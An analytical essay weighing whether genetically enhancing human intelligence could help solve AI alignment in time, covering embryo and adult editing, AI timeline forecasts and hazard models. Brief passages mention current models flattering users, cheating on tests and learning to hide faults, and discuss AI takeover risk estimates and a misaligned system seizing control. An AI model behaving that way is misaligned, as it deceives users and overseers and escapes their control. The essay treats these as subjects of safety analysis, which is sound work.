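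Injecting editing machinery into an embryo can't change a trait like intelligence very much, because it allows too few edits. The edits must be made within about a day, since an edit made after the embryo divides may reach some cells and miss others, and too much editing machinery kills the cell. Denecke and Korpan estimated in *How to Make Superbabies* that about five edits might be possible in that time. They proposed editing stem cells instead. A laboratory could make some edits, grow copies of the cells, read their DNA, discard any with mistakes, and repeat until it had made hundreds of changes. It would then have to turn an edited cell into an embryo.

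They placed most of their hopes for that last step in super-SOX, an altered protein that the stem-cell biologist Sergiy Velychko reported in 2023. It produces stem cells that resemble those of a very early embryo. Mice grown entirely from these cells survived to adulthood far more often than mice made with the standard method. The cells can't form a placenta, so they still need a donor embryo to provide one. Velychko also showed that human cells made this way could join the inner part of a mouse embryo, but that is far from showing that they can become a person. He wanted to test the method in marmosets next, which would have cost $4 million. In early 2025, the campaign to fund him had raised about $100,000.

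Current editing also falls short of what the plan requires. Researchers have edited 31 sites at once in an unusually easy-to-work-with line of human kidney cells. In early 2025, Denecke and Korpan put the record for cumulative edits at about ten. They hoped to reach dozens or hundreds in stem cells, but their company closed before doing so.

They estimated that 500 edits would raise a child's expected IQ by about 50 points. They ranked the variants from a large genetic study by effect size, then added up the effects of switching each one to the favourable version. They allowed for uncertainty about which variants were truly responsible, and corrected for the unreliability of the UK Biobank's test. They later fixed mistakes in the model, which raised the estimate to about 85 points. A change that large suggests that the original figure was much less certain than it looked.

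### How many edits would 30 points take?

In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), Denecke and Korpan's earlier proposal, they estimated that between 10,000 and 24,000 variants affect intelligence and that each is worth about 0.2 IQ points on average. An additive model assumes that a variant has the same effect whichever other variants a person carries. The number of edits needed for 30 points is then:

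30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 edits

This assumes that every edit changes a variant that affects intelligence, but most variants in a polygenic score probably don't. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so an inert variant is often inherited with an influential one nearby, and researchers can't easily tell from a genetic study which of them matters. Embryo selection still works because the inert variant marks the embryos that have the influential one, but editing only the inert variant would not change intelligence.

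If half of the edited variants are causal, each edit is worth 0.1 points on average, and a gain of 30 points takes 300 edits. The estimated effects may also be too large, because they partly reflect family background. The table shows how the two problems combine:

| Share of edited variants that are causal | Edits for 30 points if the effects are right | Edits if the true effects are half as large |
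|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 300 |
| Half | 300 | 600 |
| One-third | 450 | 900 |
| One-tenth | 1,500 | 3,000 |

A good programme would do somewhat better than this, because it would start with the variants that have the largest and best-established effects. Denecke and Korpan's original estimate of 50 points from 500 edits is 0.1 points per edit, the same figure we get by assuming that half of the edited variants are causal. Larger studies would help most, because they make it easier to tell causal variants from nearby ones.

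Supporters sometimes cite modelling that found enormous effects from only ten edits, but that work was about disease. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) calculated the effects of editing the ten most useful known variants for each of five conditions, assuming that all the variants were causal.

| Condition | Lifetime risk without editing | Modelled risk after ten edits |
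|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The risks of diabetes and heart disease fall so steeply because some people carry rare variants that protect them strongly, and gene editing could give those variants to everyone else. Researchers have found no comparable variants for intelligence. Ten edits that each added 0.2 IQ points would add 2 points in total. Depression is probably the closest parallel to intelligence in the table, since many variants of small effect contribute to it, and its risk falls least.

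Visscher and colleagues thought that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become technically possible in about 30 years, but they were highly uncertain whether this would ever be practical or desirable. They mentioned intelligence as a conceivable target but did not calculate how much editing could raise it.

### Editing the brains of adults

Editing adults' genes would suit the alignment plan best, because it could make existing researchers smarter without waiting for children to grow up. Denecke and Korpan proposed this in 2023. They would pack editing tools into tiny bubbles of fat, like those in some Covid vaccines, and inject them into the bloodstream. The bubbles would have to get past the liver without being trapped, cross the barrier between the blood and the brain, and reach most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells.

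They expected an edit in an adult to be worth much less than the same edit in an embryo. Only about half of the intended edits would succeed in a typical cell, and the ones that did would have about half the effect, because many genes do their work while the brain is developing. The activity of one gene involved in forming new neurons falls about 80-fold between the second trimester of pregnancy and the age of 27. Editing tools could reach only 90 per cent of the variants, another 2 per cent would be too dangerous to touch, and mistakes would cancel about 5 per cent of the benefit:

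0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

Adults would therefore get about a fifth of the gain. With the genetic data available in 2023, perfect edits would add at most about 30 points in an embryo and about 6 in an adult. Denecke and Korpan thought data from three million people could raise the adult gain above 100 points if doctors could make 2,500 edits in each cell. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling was 30 to 45 points.

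The estimate that edits keep half their effect in adults is a guess. About 84 per cent of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, so some edits would probably have an effect. But a gene can be active in an adult without affecting how well that adult thinks, and an edit can't redo the brain's development. A LessWrong reviewer who admired the proposal's ambition doubted that it could enhance adults substantially, because much of adult ability depends on how the brain developed.

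Existing treatments are far simpler. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby named KJ Muldoon a custom-made editor to correct a single faulty DNA letter in his liver cells. The liver is the easiest organ to reach because it naturally collects the fat bubbles that carry the editor through the blood. In 2023 Denecke and Korpan found 17 clinical trials of CRISPR treatments, none of which targeted more than one gene. They gave their own method a 10 per cent chance of being ready for human tests within five years. By 2025 they had turned most of their attention to embryos.

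Brain implants and drugs are the main options that don't involve genes. Benson-Tilsen estimates that current implants make fewer than 10,000 connections with the brain, while a major improvement in problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, and nobody knows what signals a computer should send to the brain to make it think better. He suggests connecting brain areas, or even two people's brains, to each other instead, but that would also require much better implants. He dismisses drugs as too weak. Stimulants such as modafinil help people stay awake, but Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, urge caution about sleeping less, because sleep has important functions that scientists don't fully understand.

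### Would the predictions hold so far outside the normal range?

Polygenic scores come from studies of people who mostly have IQs between 70 and 130. Strong enhancement would apply those scores to genomes unlike any in the studies. If the score's correlation with IQ is 0.45, raising a child's expected IQ by 30 points means raising the score by 30 ÷ (15 × 0.45), or 4.4 SDs. Only about one person in 200,000 has a score that high, which makes it far rarer than an IQ of 130. A gain of 50 points requires raising the score by 7.4 SDs, to a level that probably nobody in history has had.

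The difference arises because most people with an IQ of 150 also had favourable variants that the polygenic score misses, a good environment, and luck. A laboratory that can only control the score has to raise it much further to reach the same IQ. A more predictive score would need a smaller increase. If its correlation with IQ were 0.71, a gain of 50 points would take an increase of 4.7 SDs, and about one person in 700,000 naturally has a score that far above average.

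Denecke and Korpan expect their additive model to work throughout the human range and probably a little beyond. The model implies that the best combination of existing variants would produce an IQ of about 900, but they expect it to fail somewhere before that point. Visscher and colleagues agree that most genetic variation behaves additively, in both human studies and animal breeding experiments.

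That evidence doesn't rule out trouble at the extremes. Suppose many variants affect how readily neurons form new connections, and most people's neurons form slightly too few. Every variant that increases the number would look beneficial in a study because no volunteer has enough of them to exceed the best level, but someone with 300 of them might far exceed it.

Defenders of the extrapolation point to farm animals. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, breeders have made chickens about 40 SDs heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by bringing existing variants together in one bird. In humans, geneticists found an exceptionally high polygenic score for height in Shawn Bradley, a former basketball player who is 2.29 metres tall and has no known growth disorder. These cases show that additive effects can add up to large differences in some traits. But breeders weigh every generation of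 chickens and breed only from those that do well, so they find out when a combination fails. Modern meat chickens are also unhealthy. The roadmap attributes this to breeders caring more about meat than health, and recommends keeping the first enhanced people mostly within the natural human range.

A genetic score would lose accuracy over repeated rounds of selection. The score relies on marker variants that are inherited along with the causal ones, but paired chromosomes exchange pieces in each generation, which can separate the two. Two points on a chromosome that are 100,000 DNA letters apart separate about once in a thousand transmissions, or once in a hundred over ten rounds, so nearby markers would stay useful. Markers that work because they identify a whole family or ancestry would fail much sooner, especially after a laboratory mixed cells from many donors. Selection also first uses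 up the variation that the score can detect. Cattle breeders deal with both problems by updating their predictions with measurements from each new generation, but a laboratory couldn't do this if it never let the intermediate generations grow up, because it couldn't measure their traits.

**Harmful side effects.** Many variants affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Visscher and colleagues consider this the norm, and warn that a genome edited for a very large change might not be viable. Branwen replies that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with less disease. Denecke and Korpan add that an editor would have enough variants to choose from to leave out any with known drawbacks. This is a good answer for common diseases, which researchers have studied in hundreds of thousands of people, but a weaker one for problems in the womb. Genetic studies recruit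 people who survived to adulthood, so they can't show which combinations of variants kill embryos.

**Editing errors.** If each edit has a small chance q of damaging DNA somewhere else, the chance that n edits cause no damage is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per edit, only about 5 per cent of cells would come through 300 edits undamaged. At 0.1 per cent, about 74 per cent would. This may be manageable in stem cells, because a laboratory can check the DNA after each batch of edits and keep only the undamaged cells, but nobody can inspect every neuron in an adult's brain. Denecke and Korpan are somewhat reassured that a typical neuron has already picked up about 1,500 random mutations by the age of 45, though editing tools are more likely to cause damage near important genes.

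### Why didn't evolution already do it?

If a few hundred small genetic changes could make people far more intelligent without harming them, it is surprising that evolution hasn't already made those changes. Bostrom and Sandberg turned this puzzle into a practical test in 2009 and updated it with van der Merwe in 2021. Before trying an enhancement, they would ask why humans don't already have it. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement, or people may want something that evolution doesn't reward.

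There are plausible answers of all three kinds for intelligence. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but is trivial for most people in rich countries. Large heads made birth dangerous before caesarean sections. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that abstract reasoning is more useful now than it was for hunter-gatherers. Benson-Tilsen stresses that new harmful mutations keep appearing and that there is a limit to how fast natural selection can remove them, especially when each one lowers IQ by only a fraction of a point.

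Evolution may also not have finished raising intelligence. A study of ancient DNA from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard found that variants now associated with higher test scores and more schooling became more common in western Eurasia after the last ice age. This suggests there was still room for improvement, although genetic scores based on modern people may not measure the same thing in ancient ones.

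Each of these answers applies to only some variants. Removing a rare, mildly harmful mutation probably has little downside. Replacing a common variant that lowers intelligence seems riskier, because the variant may have survived by doing something useful that nobody has measured. But studies estimate the effects of common variants more accurately, so people choosing edits would prefer to target those, even though changing rare variants is often safer.

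The simplest reply from defenders of genetic enhancement is that exceptionally intelligent people already exist, and many are healthy. John von Neumann's brain worked, so human biology must allow for a brain like his. This is a strong argument that an IQ of 160 is possible, but a weaker one that editing could produce it safely, because a person with von Neumann's ability and an unprecedented polygenic score would have a different genome from his. Visscher and colleagues suggest limiting edits to combinations of protective variants that already occur in living people, which would reduce this risk but also limit the gain.

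Cloning a brilliant person would avoid the problem, since the genome has already produced one healthy adult. Branwen estimated that a clone of the best available donor would score 45 to 60 points above average, after allowing for the part of the donor's ability that didn't come from genes. But cloned mammals often have birth defects, and few parents would want to raise a stranger's clone.

Benson-Tilsen is aiming higher than this. He wants many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, which he thinks the problems of AI may require. That would be an IQ of 205, and on a bell curve fewer than one person in 700 billion would score that high. Only about 120 billion people have ever been born, so probably no one has ever reached that level. Von Neumann's example doesn't show that such a brain would work.

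## Would enhanced people grow up in time?

Even if the science went well, the first strongly enhanced children would start work as researchers in the early 2050s, and they might need another twenty years to solve alignment. Some prominent forecasters now think AI could surpass people at almost everything before 2030. Embryo methods can therefore help only if AI develops much more slowly than that, or if governments stop it for decades.

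### Adding up the years

Scientists would have to develop a method, some country would have to permit it, enough parents would have to use it, and the children would have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen thinks a project with $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. If childhood takes about 20 years, the first group would reach adulthood between 2051 and 2056. Millidge expects development and deployment to take 15 to 30 years and childhood at least 20. Adding a few years for the research itself, he estimates a total of at least 40 to 50 years.

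Millidge imagines an industry that produces millions of enhanced children a year in artificial wombs, although nobody has yet kept a mammal alive in such a device from fertilisation to birth. Benson-Tilsen's plan needs only a first group of children from ordinary pregnancies.

But the plan doesn't end when the children grow up. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen modelled what would happen once an enhancement method existed. He assumed that the enhanced people would have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years. They would then have to get through ten stages of research, one after another, at an average of two years each. Adding those stages to his development estimate gives almost the same total as Millidge's:

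| Stage | Benson-Tilsen | Millidge |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the method | 5–10 years, if well funded | 15–30 years, including wide deployment |
| Childhood | about 20 years | at least 20 years |
| Solving alignment | about 20 years | some years |
| Total | 45–50 years | at least 40–50 years |

Benson-Tilsen's figure for development depends on funding that nobody has offered. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend at most $4 million on human enhancement in 2026, and at that rate it would take 50 years to spend $200 million. Private companies are also funding some of the same biological research.

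Childhood might be a little shorter for people this able. John von Neumann, for example, had published two major mathematical papers by the age of 19. But a cautious regulator might want to see lightly enhanced children reach adulthood in good health before allowing larger changes, which would delay those changes by about 20 years.

Uptake would probably be slow as well. More than four decades after the first IVF birth, IVF accounts for only about one American birth in 40. Some parents might put off having children to wait for a better version of the technology. If clinics produced a thousand strongly enhanced children a year and one in a hundred went into alignment, the field would gain ten such researchers a year, starting two decades later.

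### Where would it be legal?

Choosing among embryos by polygenic score is legal in the United States, but using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy is effectively banned. Researchers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test such a procedure on people. In December 2015, Congress added a condition to the agency's budget that stops it from considering any application involving an embryo with a heritable genetic modification, and Congress has repeatedly renewed that condition. The law treats these applications as if the FDA had never received them, so a trial can't begin. The condition expires with each budget, so Congress could end the ban by leaving it out. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, but the full committee soon restored it. Privately funded scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory in most states.

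In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act permanently bans clinics from transferring embryos with altered DNA, except in a procedure that prevents mitochondrial disease. It also requires eggs and sperm to come from a person's ovaries or testes, which rules out the laboratory-grown eggs that iterated embryo selection would need. Scientists with a licence may edit embryos for research if they don't grow them beyond 14 days.

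China had no specific criminal offence covering He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, so a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime since March 2021, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Ethical guidelines issued in 2024 also prohibit clinical research on heritable editing.

These bans cause little delay while the methods don't work, because scientists can legally do most of the early research. They would cause more if they were still in force when a method was ready. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen expects the legal obstacles to be manageable once the techniques prove safe and effective, partly because so many parents want to protect their children from disease. ("Reprogenetics" is his word for genetic methods that parents use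 on behalf of future children.) Britain's exception for mitochondrial donation is a precedent. Parliament legalised the procedure in 2015, the regulator confirmed the first births in 2023, and by mid-2025 doctors had reported eight babies. But that procedure prevents a devastating illness, and legislators might well allow editing for the same purpose without allowing it for intelligence.

The start-ups that want to edit embryos also talk about disease, and neither Preventive nor Manhattan Genomics launched with a plan to raise intelligence. Preventive announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether heritable editing could be safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI (D'Agostino, *Optimized Offspring*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had looked into working in countries where editing is allowed, such as the United Arab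 Emirates. Manhattan Genomics, which also launched in 2025, wants to correct single-gene diseases and planned to begin with animals.

The underlying science is improving. In June 2026, a team at Columbia University reported editing early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than older CRISPR experiments caused. The team used base editing, which changes individual DNA letters without cutting both strands. Dieter Egli, who led the research, told reporters that the technique wasn't ready for reproductive use. The technique is also far from being able to make the hundreds of edits that strong enhancement would require.

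### When might dangerous AI arrive?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. At that rate, a child born today would turn 20 after about 67 more doublings. No trend could last that long, but even a small fraction of those doublings would transform AI before the child started school.

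Some critics think the test makes AI look more capable than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's tasks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At the stricter standard of 80 per cent success, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's rate of growth, AI would close that gap in about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure was growing much more slowly than the projections. If it doubled only once a year, closing the gap would take a little over five years, which is still short compared with a childhood.

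The growth rate seems fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Consistent errors in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that amounts to only about four months of progress.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90 per cent of human professionals on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as they do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 per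 cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates are the most favourable to enhancement. Combining the experts' answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance that AGI won't exist in 2065, around the time Millidge's enhanced researchers might be getting started. But the panel may underestimate the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability would take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' predictions with progress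 over the previous 18 months and found that experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

**The short forecasts.** Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By his definition in Wells (2026), *Driverless*, a takeover means that AI systems are in charge and pursuing their own goals, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have as little hope as someone trying to stop the US military alone.

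In an interview a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that he put the chance of a takeover within three years near 50 per cent if the companies took no active steps to prevent it.

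The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has reached similar conclusions. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the contributing forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without it. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave the superhuman researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasts that change this quickly could change back, but enhanced people would grow up in time only if the forecasts were wrong by decades.

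Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should be very confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He argues that current models are skilled mainly in areas where people have produced plenty of training data, learn far less efficiently than people, and rarely come up with good new concepts. He also doubts that AI will greatly speed up the most important AI research, because he thinks a shortage of programming isn't the main limit on it.

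Recent events have weakened both arguments. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Proving new theorems takes more than copying known ones. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Benson-Tilsen could still be right that the last steps to AGI need ideas that current systems can't produce, but there is now less reason to assign this a high probability.

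### How much is a ten-year head start worth?

Benson-Tilsen has a simple model for deciding whether to hurry. Suppose dangerous AI has the same chance h of arriving each year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is:

(1 − h)ᵗ

If enhancement rescues humanity in year 40 instead of year 50, the earlier date helps only if dangerous AI would have arrived in the ten years between. The reduction in risk is therefore:

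(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

With a yearly chance of 5 per cent, this is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.129 − 0.077, so bringing the rescue forward by ten years lowers the total risk by about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent a year the benefit falls to about 1 point, and at 30 per cent it is almost zero.

| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | Chance it hasn't arrived by year 25 | By year 40 | By year 50 | Benefit of a rescue in year 40 instead of 50 |
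|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 45% | 36% | 8 points |
| 5% | 28% | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| 10% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 1 in 265 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 70,000 | 0.01 points |
| 30% | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 56 million | 0.00006 points |

Benson-Tilsen called 10 per cent a year an extremely aggressive assumption, but Christiano's estimates are now at least that high. His 50 per cent chance over three years is equivalent to about 21 per cent a year, and his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is slightly above the table's last row.

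The benefit is largest at a yearly chance of about 2 per cent. If the danger is much lower, those ten years contain little to prevent, and if it is much higher, help almost certainly comes too late either way. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a result similar to the 5 per cent row. Its experts put the chance of AGI arriving between 2065 and 2100 at about 20 per cent, which is nearly 6 percentage points per decade if spread evenly.

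In the more detailed 2022 version, the ten stages of research can take more or less time than expected. If the yearly danger is 5 per cent, having an enhancement method ready in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it ready in 10 years instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8 points. If the yearly danger is 30 per cent, the 5-year head start would lower the risk by about 5 in 10 million.

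The model makes several generous assumptions. The most important is that enhancement will rescue humanity if the enhanced people have enough time. If the chance of that were only 30 per cent, the benefit would fall from 5 points to 1.5. The model also assumes that AGI is certain to be catastrophic without the rescue. If the chance of catastrophe were one in two, the 1.5 points would halve to less than 1. Finally, the model assumes that someone can bring the rescue forward by ten years, and that working on enhancement doesn't change when AI arrives.

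Assuming a constant yearly danger is also unrealistic, and it understates the value of enhancement. If superintelligence hadn't arrived by 2045, someone who had expected it within three years would probably conclude that they had misunderstood AI and lower their estimate of the danger from 30 per cent a year. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 per cent chance that the yearly danger is 30 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that current methods will stall and leave it at 2 per cent. The ten-year head start is then worth about 1.6 points, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that AI stalls. Enhancement is therefore useful mainly if short timelines turn out to be wrong.

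Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that embryo methods would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years. His case for funding them anyway depends partly on how few people work on them. He asks whether a newcomer would prefer to be the 3,000th person in AI safety, the 300th in AI regulation or the third trying to accelerate enhancement. This is a reasonable argument for spending a small share of the available funding on enhancement, especially since some funders have turned him down because they expect AGI too soon. He also recommends making enhancement a top priority even if AI is only a few years away, and the argument is less persuasive for that.

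### Would enhancing adults be quicker?

Adult methods would avoid the 20-year wait. They would also avoid the bans on heritable editing, because changes to an adult's brain cells don't pass to their children. Regulators already assess gene therapies for patients, but they would be more reluctant to let healthy volunteers take the same risks.

Benson-Tilsen says he would work on adult methods if he thought they could produce strong enhancement in less than a couple of decades. If someone set up an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he would probably leave genetics to join it. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades too. Unlike geneticists, researchers working on adult brains have no large dataset to learn from, so they would have to try something, wait perhaps a year, and get one result. Volunteers get better at intelligence tests with practice, which makes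 small improvements hard to detect. Even a successful treatment might take years to show its full effect, because the person would still have to develop new ways of thinking. Animal experiments could test whether a treatment is safe but couldn't show whether it makes people smarter.

This argument is better evidence that adult enhancement is uncertain than that it is slow. If each round of experiments took two years, researchers could complete 12 to 15 rounds before the first enhanced children grew up, and more if they tested several methods at once. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, since no adult treatment has yet produced a large gain. An embryo method is more likely to work eventually, but it can't help until the children grow up.

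If timelines are short, a small chance of solving alignment early can be worth more than a certainty of solving it much later. An adult method that might solve alignment in year 15 is a better choice than an embryo method that is sure to solve it in year 45 if the adult method's chance of success is greater than (1 − h)³⁰, where h is the yearly danger. That threshold is about 21 per cent if the yearly danger is 5 per cent, about 4 per cent if it is 10 per cent, and one in 44,000 if it is 30 per cent. Anyone who shares Christiano's view of AI should therefore prefer adult methods, even if they are very unlikely to work.

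### Could AI speed up the biology?

MIRI suggests in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that AI designed for biotechnology might accelerate research on enhancement. It could help to identify which genetic variants affect intelligence, design more accurate editing proteins or find better ways to grow eggs from stem cells. These are bottlenecks, and several resemble problems AI has already helped with.

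AI can't make children grow up faster, however. If it produced a perfect embryo method tomorrow, the first enhanced adults would still be about 20 years away. If dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it won't arrive before then is 36 per cent. That falls to 12 per cent if the yearly chance is 10 per cent, and to about 1 in 1,250 if it is 30 per cent. AI would speed up methods for enhancing adults more, because most of the time they need is for research.

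General-purpose AI that speeds up biology would also speed up AI research, probably by more. An AI company can test an idea in days and release a new model within hours of deciding to, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow and animals to give birth, and then for regulators to approve a trial. Tools that only do biology would avoid this problem if companies could build them without advancing general AI.

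### Why the plan needs a halt

MIRI's plan depends on a halt to frontier AI development because MIRI accepts that enhanced people would lose a race against AI. Even if relatively weak AI made it possible to make people smarter than Einstein, MIRI doubts that they could design a safe superintelligence during an arms race. It expects a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades to do it. MIRI also says readers who dislike enhancement can still support a shutdown and argue about enhancement afterwards.

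The hazard model shows how much depends on the halt. Suppose the yearly danger is 30 per cent, but in two years governments impose a halt that keeps it at 1 per cent until enhanced researchers solve alignment in year 40. The chance of getting that far is:

0.7² × 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.33

Without the halt, the chance of surviving until year 40 would be about 1 in 1.6 million. The halt also makes hurrying worthwhile, because a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 would raise the chance of surviving until it came from 30 to 33 per cent.

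A short halt would achieve very little. If it ended after ten years and the danger returned to 30 per cent a year, the chance of reaching year 40 would be about 1 in 49,000. Governments would have to keep the ban in place for nearly four decades, through many elections and changes of leadership, while computers became cheaper and AI became easier to build. Christiano proposes a far more modest pause. Constantin reports that he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly 6 to 12. After 12 months, a child born from an embryo edited today would still be an infant.

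Benson-Tilsen considers a pause a top priority too. He thinks governments could probably ban huge training runs, since data centres are easy to find, but not theoretical research by people with ordinary computers. Any ban would therefore become less effective over time, and humanity would need a permanent solution before it failed. He calculates that having such a solution a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. This is a good reason to begin enhancement research before a pause starts, because a programme that began ten years earlier would shorten the pause needed.

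If governments never impose a halt, MIRI's argument gives no reason to expect enhancement to help with alignment, although MIRI would still favour it for its other benefits. Benson-Tilsen would continue with enhancement even then, because he gives more weight to the chance that AGI is still decades away.

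## Would enhanced people make better alignment researchers?

Even if governments held AI back for forty years, enhanced people would help with alignment only if they were better at it than today's researchers. MIRI expects them to be better mainly because they would know when they were wrong. The best evidence on very able people is about how much they invent and publish, not whether they know when they are wrong.

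### The first-try argument

MIRI's reasoning has five steps:

1. At some point, someone will switch on an AI system that could defeat humanity. If it is misaligned, nobody gets a second attempt.
2. Experiments on weaker systems are a poor guide to how it will behave, because those systems never had a realistic chance of winning.
3. Its builders must therefore work out in advance, from theory, whether their alignment method is sound.
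4. Today's researchers can't do this reliably, because they mistake attractive ideas for correct ones.
5. People somewhat abler than the greatest scientists in history might manage it.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen also stresses the need for theory. Trial and error can usually make up for a poor understanding of the subject, but not when a failed attempt would kill everyone.

The first step holds only if people could not recover from the first serious failure. A misaligned system might instead try to seize control and fail, or do great but recoverable damage, especially if other AI systems of similar ability opposed it. People would then learn from the failure.

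Many AI developers reject the second step and treat alignment as ordinary engineering. They train a model, look for bad behaviour, correct it and use what they learned on the next model. Current models sometimes flatter users and cheat on tests, so developers have real failures to study. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, most lessons from the last harmless model should apply to the first dangerous one.

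Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that a method that worked on one model will work on the next. Developers can correct failures in harmless models, so the move to the first dangerous model carries only a 5 per cent risk of disaster. But every later model is dangerous too, and the chance of getting through ten such moves without a disaster is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Ordinary engineering would have to become more reliable as the models became more capable, or eventually produce a permanent solution.

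In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives reasons why alignment might resist this approach. Most of the important problems may appear only in actual AGI, so experiments on today's systems would reveal little about them. Progress often means discovering that a class of solutions can't work. He compares this to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that several types of proof can't settle it, and someone who doesn't know those results will probably spend years on a hopeless one. If alignment is similar, a researcher has to keep many constraints in mind at once, and a few exceptional people might achieve more than many good ones.

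Nobody can test these claims directly until the dangerous system exists. But even the engineering approach depends on judgement, because training that removes a fault and training that teaches a model to hide it can produce the same test results. The disagreement affects the case for enhancement. If ordinary research can solve alignment, more good researchers will mean more progress. None of them would need to be more capable than Einstein, so the field could hire people who are already alive.

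### How reliable would their judgement have to be?

Suppose one proposed solution in a hundred is sound. A good researcher accepts 90 per cent of the sound proposals and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. The chance that a proposal is sound, given that this researcher accepts it, is:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

About eleven out of twelve accepted proposals would be unsound. For nine out of ten to be sound, the researcher would have to accept only about one in a thousand unsound proposals, a hundred times fewer than before.

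Three ordinary researchers could do almost as well if all of them had to approve a proposal and their mistakes were independent. They would approve only one in a thousand unsound proposals (0.1³), and about 88 per cent of the proposals they accepted would be sound. However, having plenty of colleagues didn't help the alchemists, because they shared the same misconceptions. An early group of enhanced people might have this problem too. Benson-Tilsen lists the possibility that they would form a close community, make the same errors about AI and check one another's flaws less.

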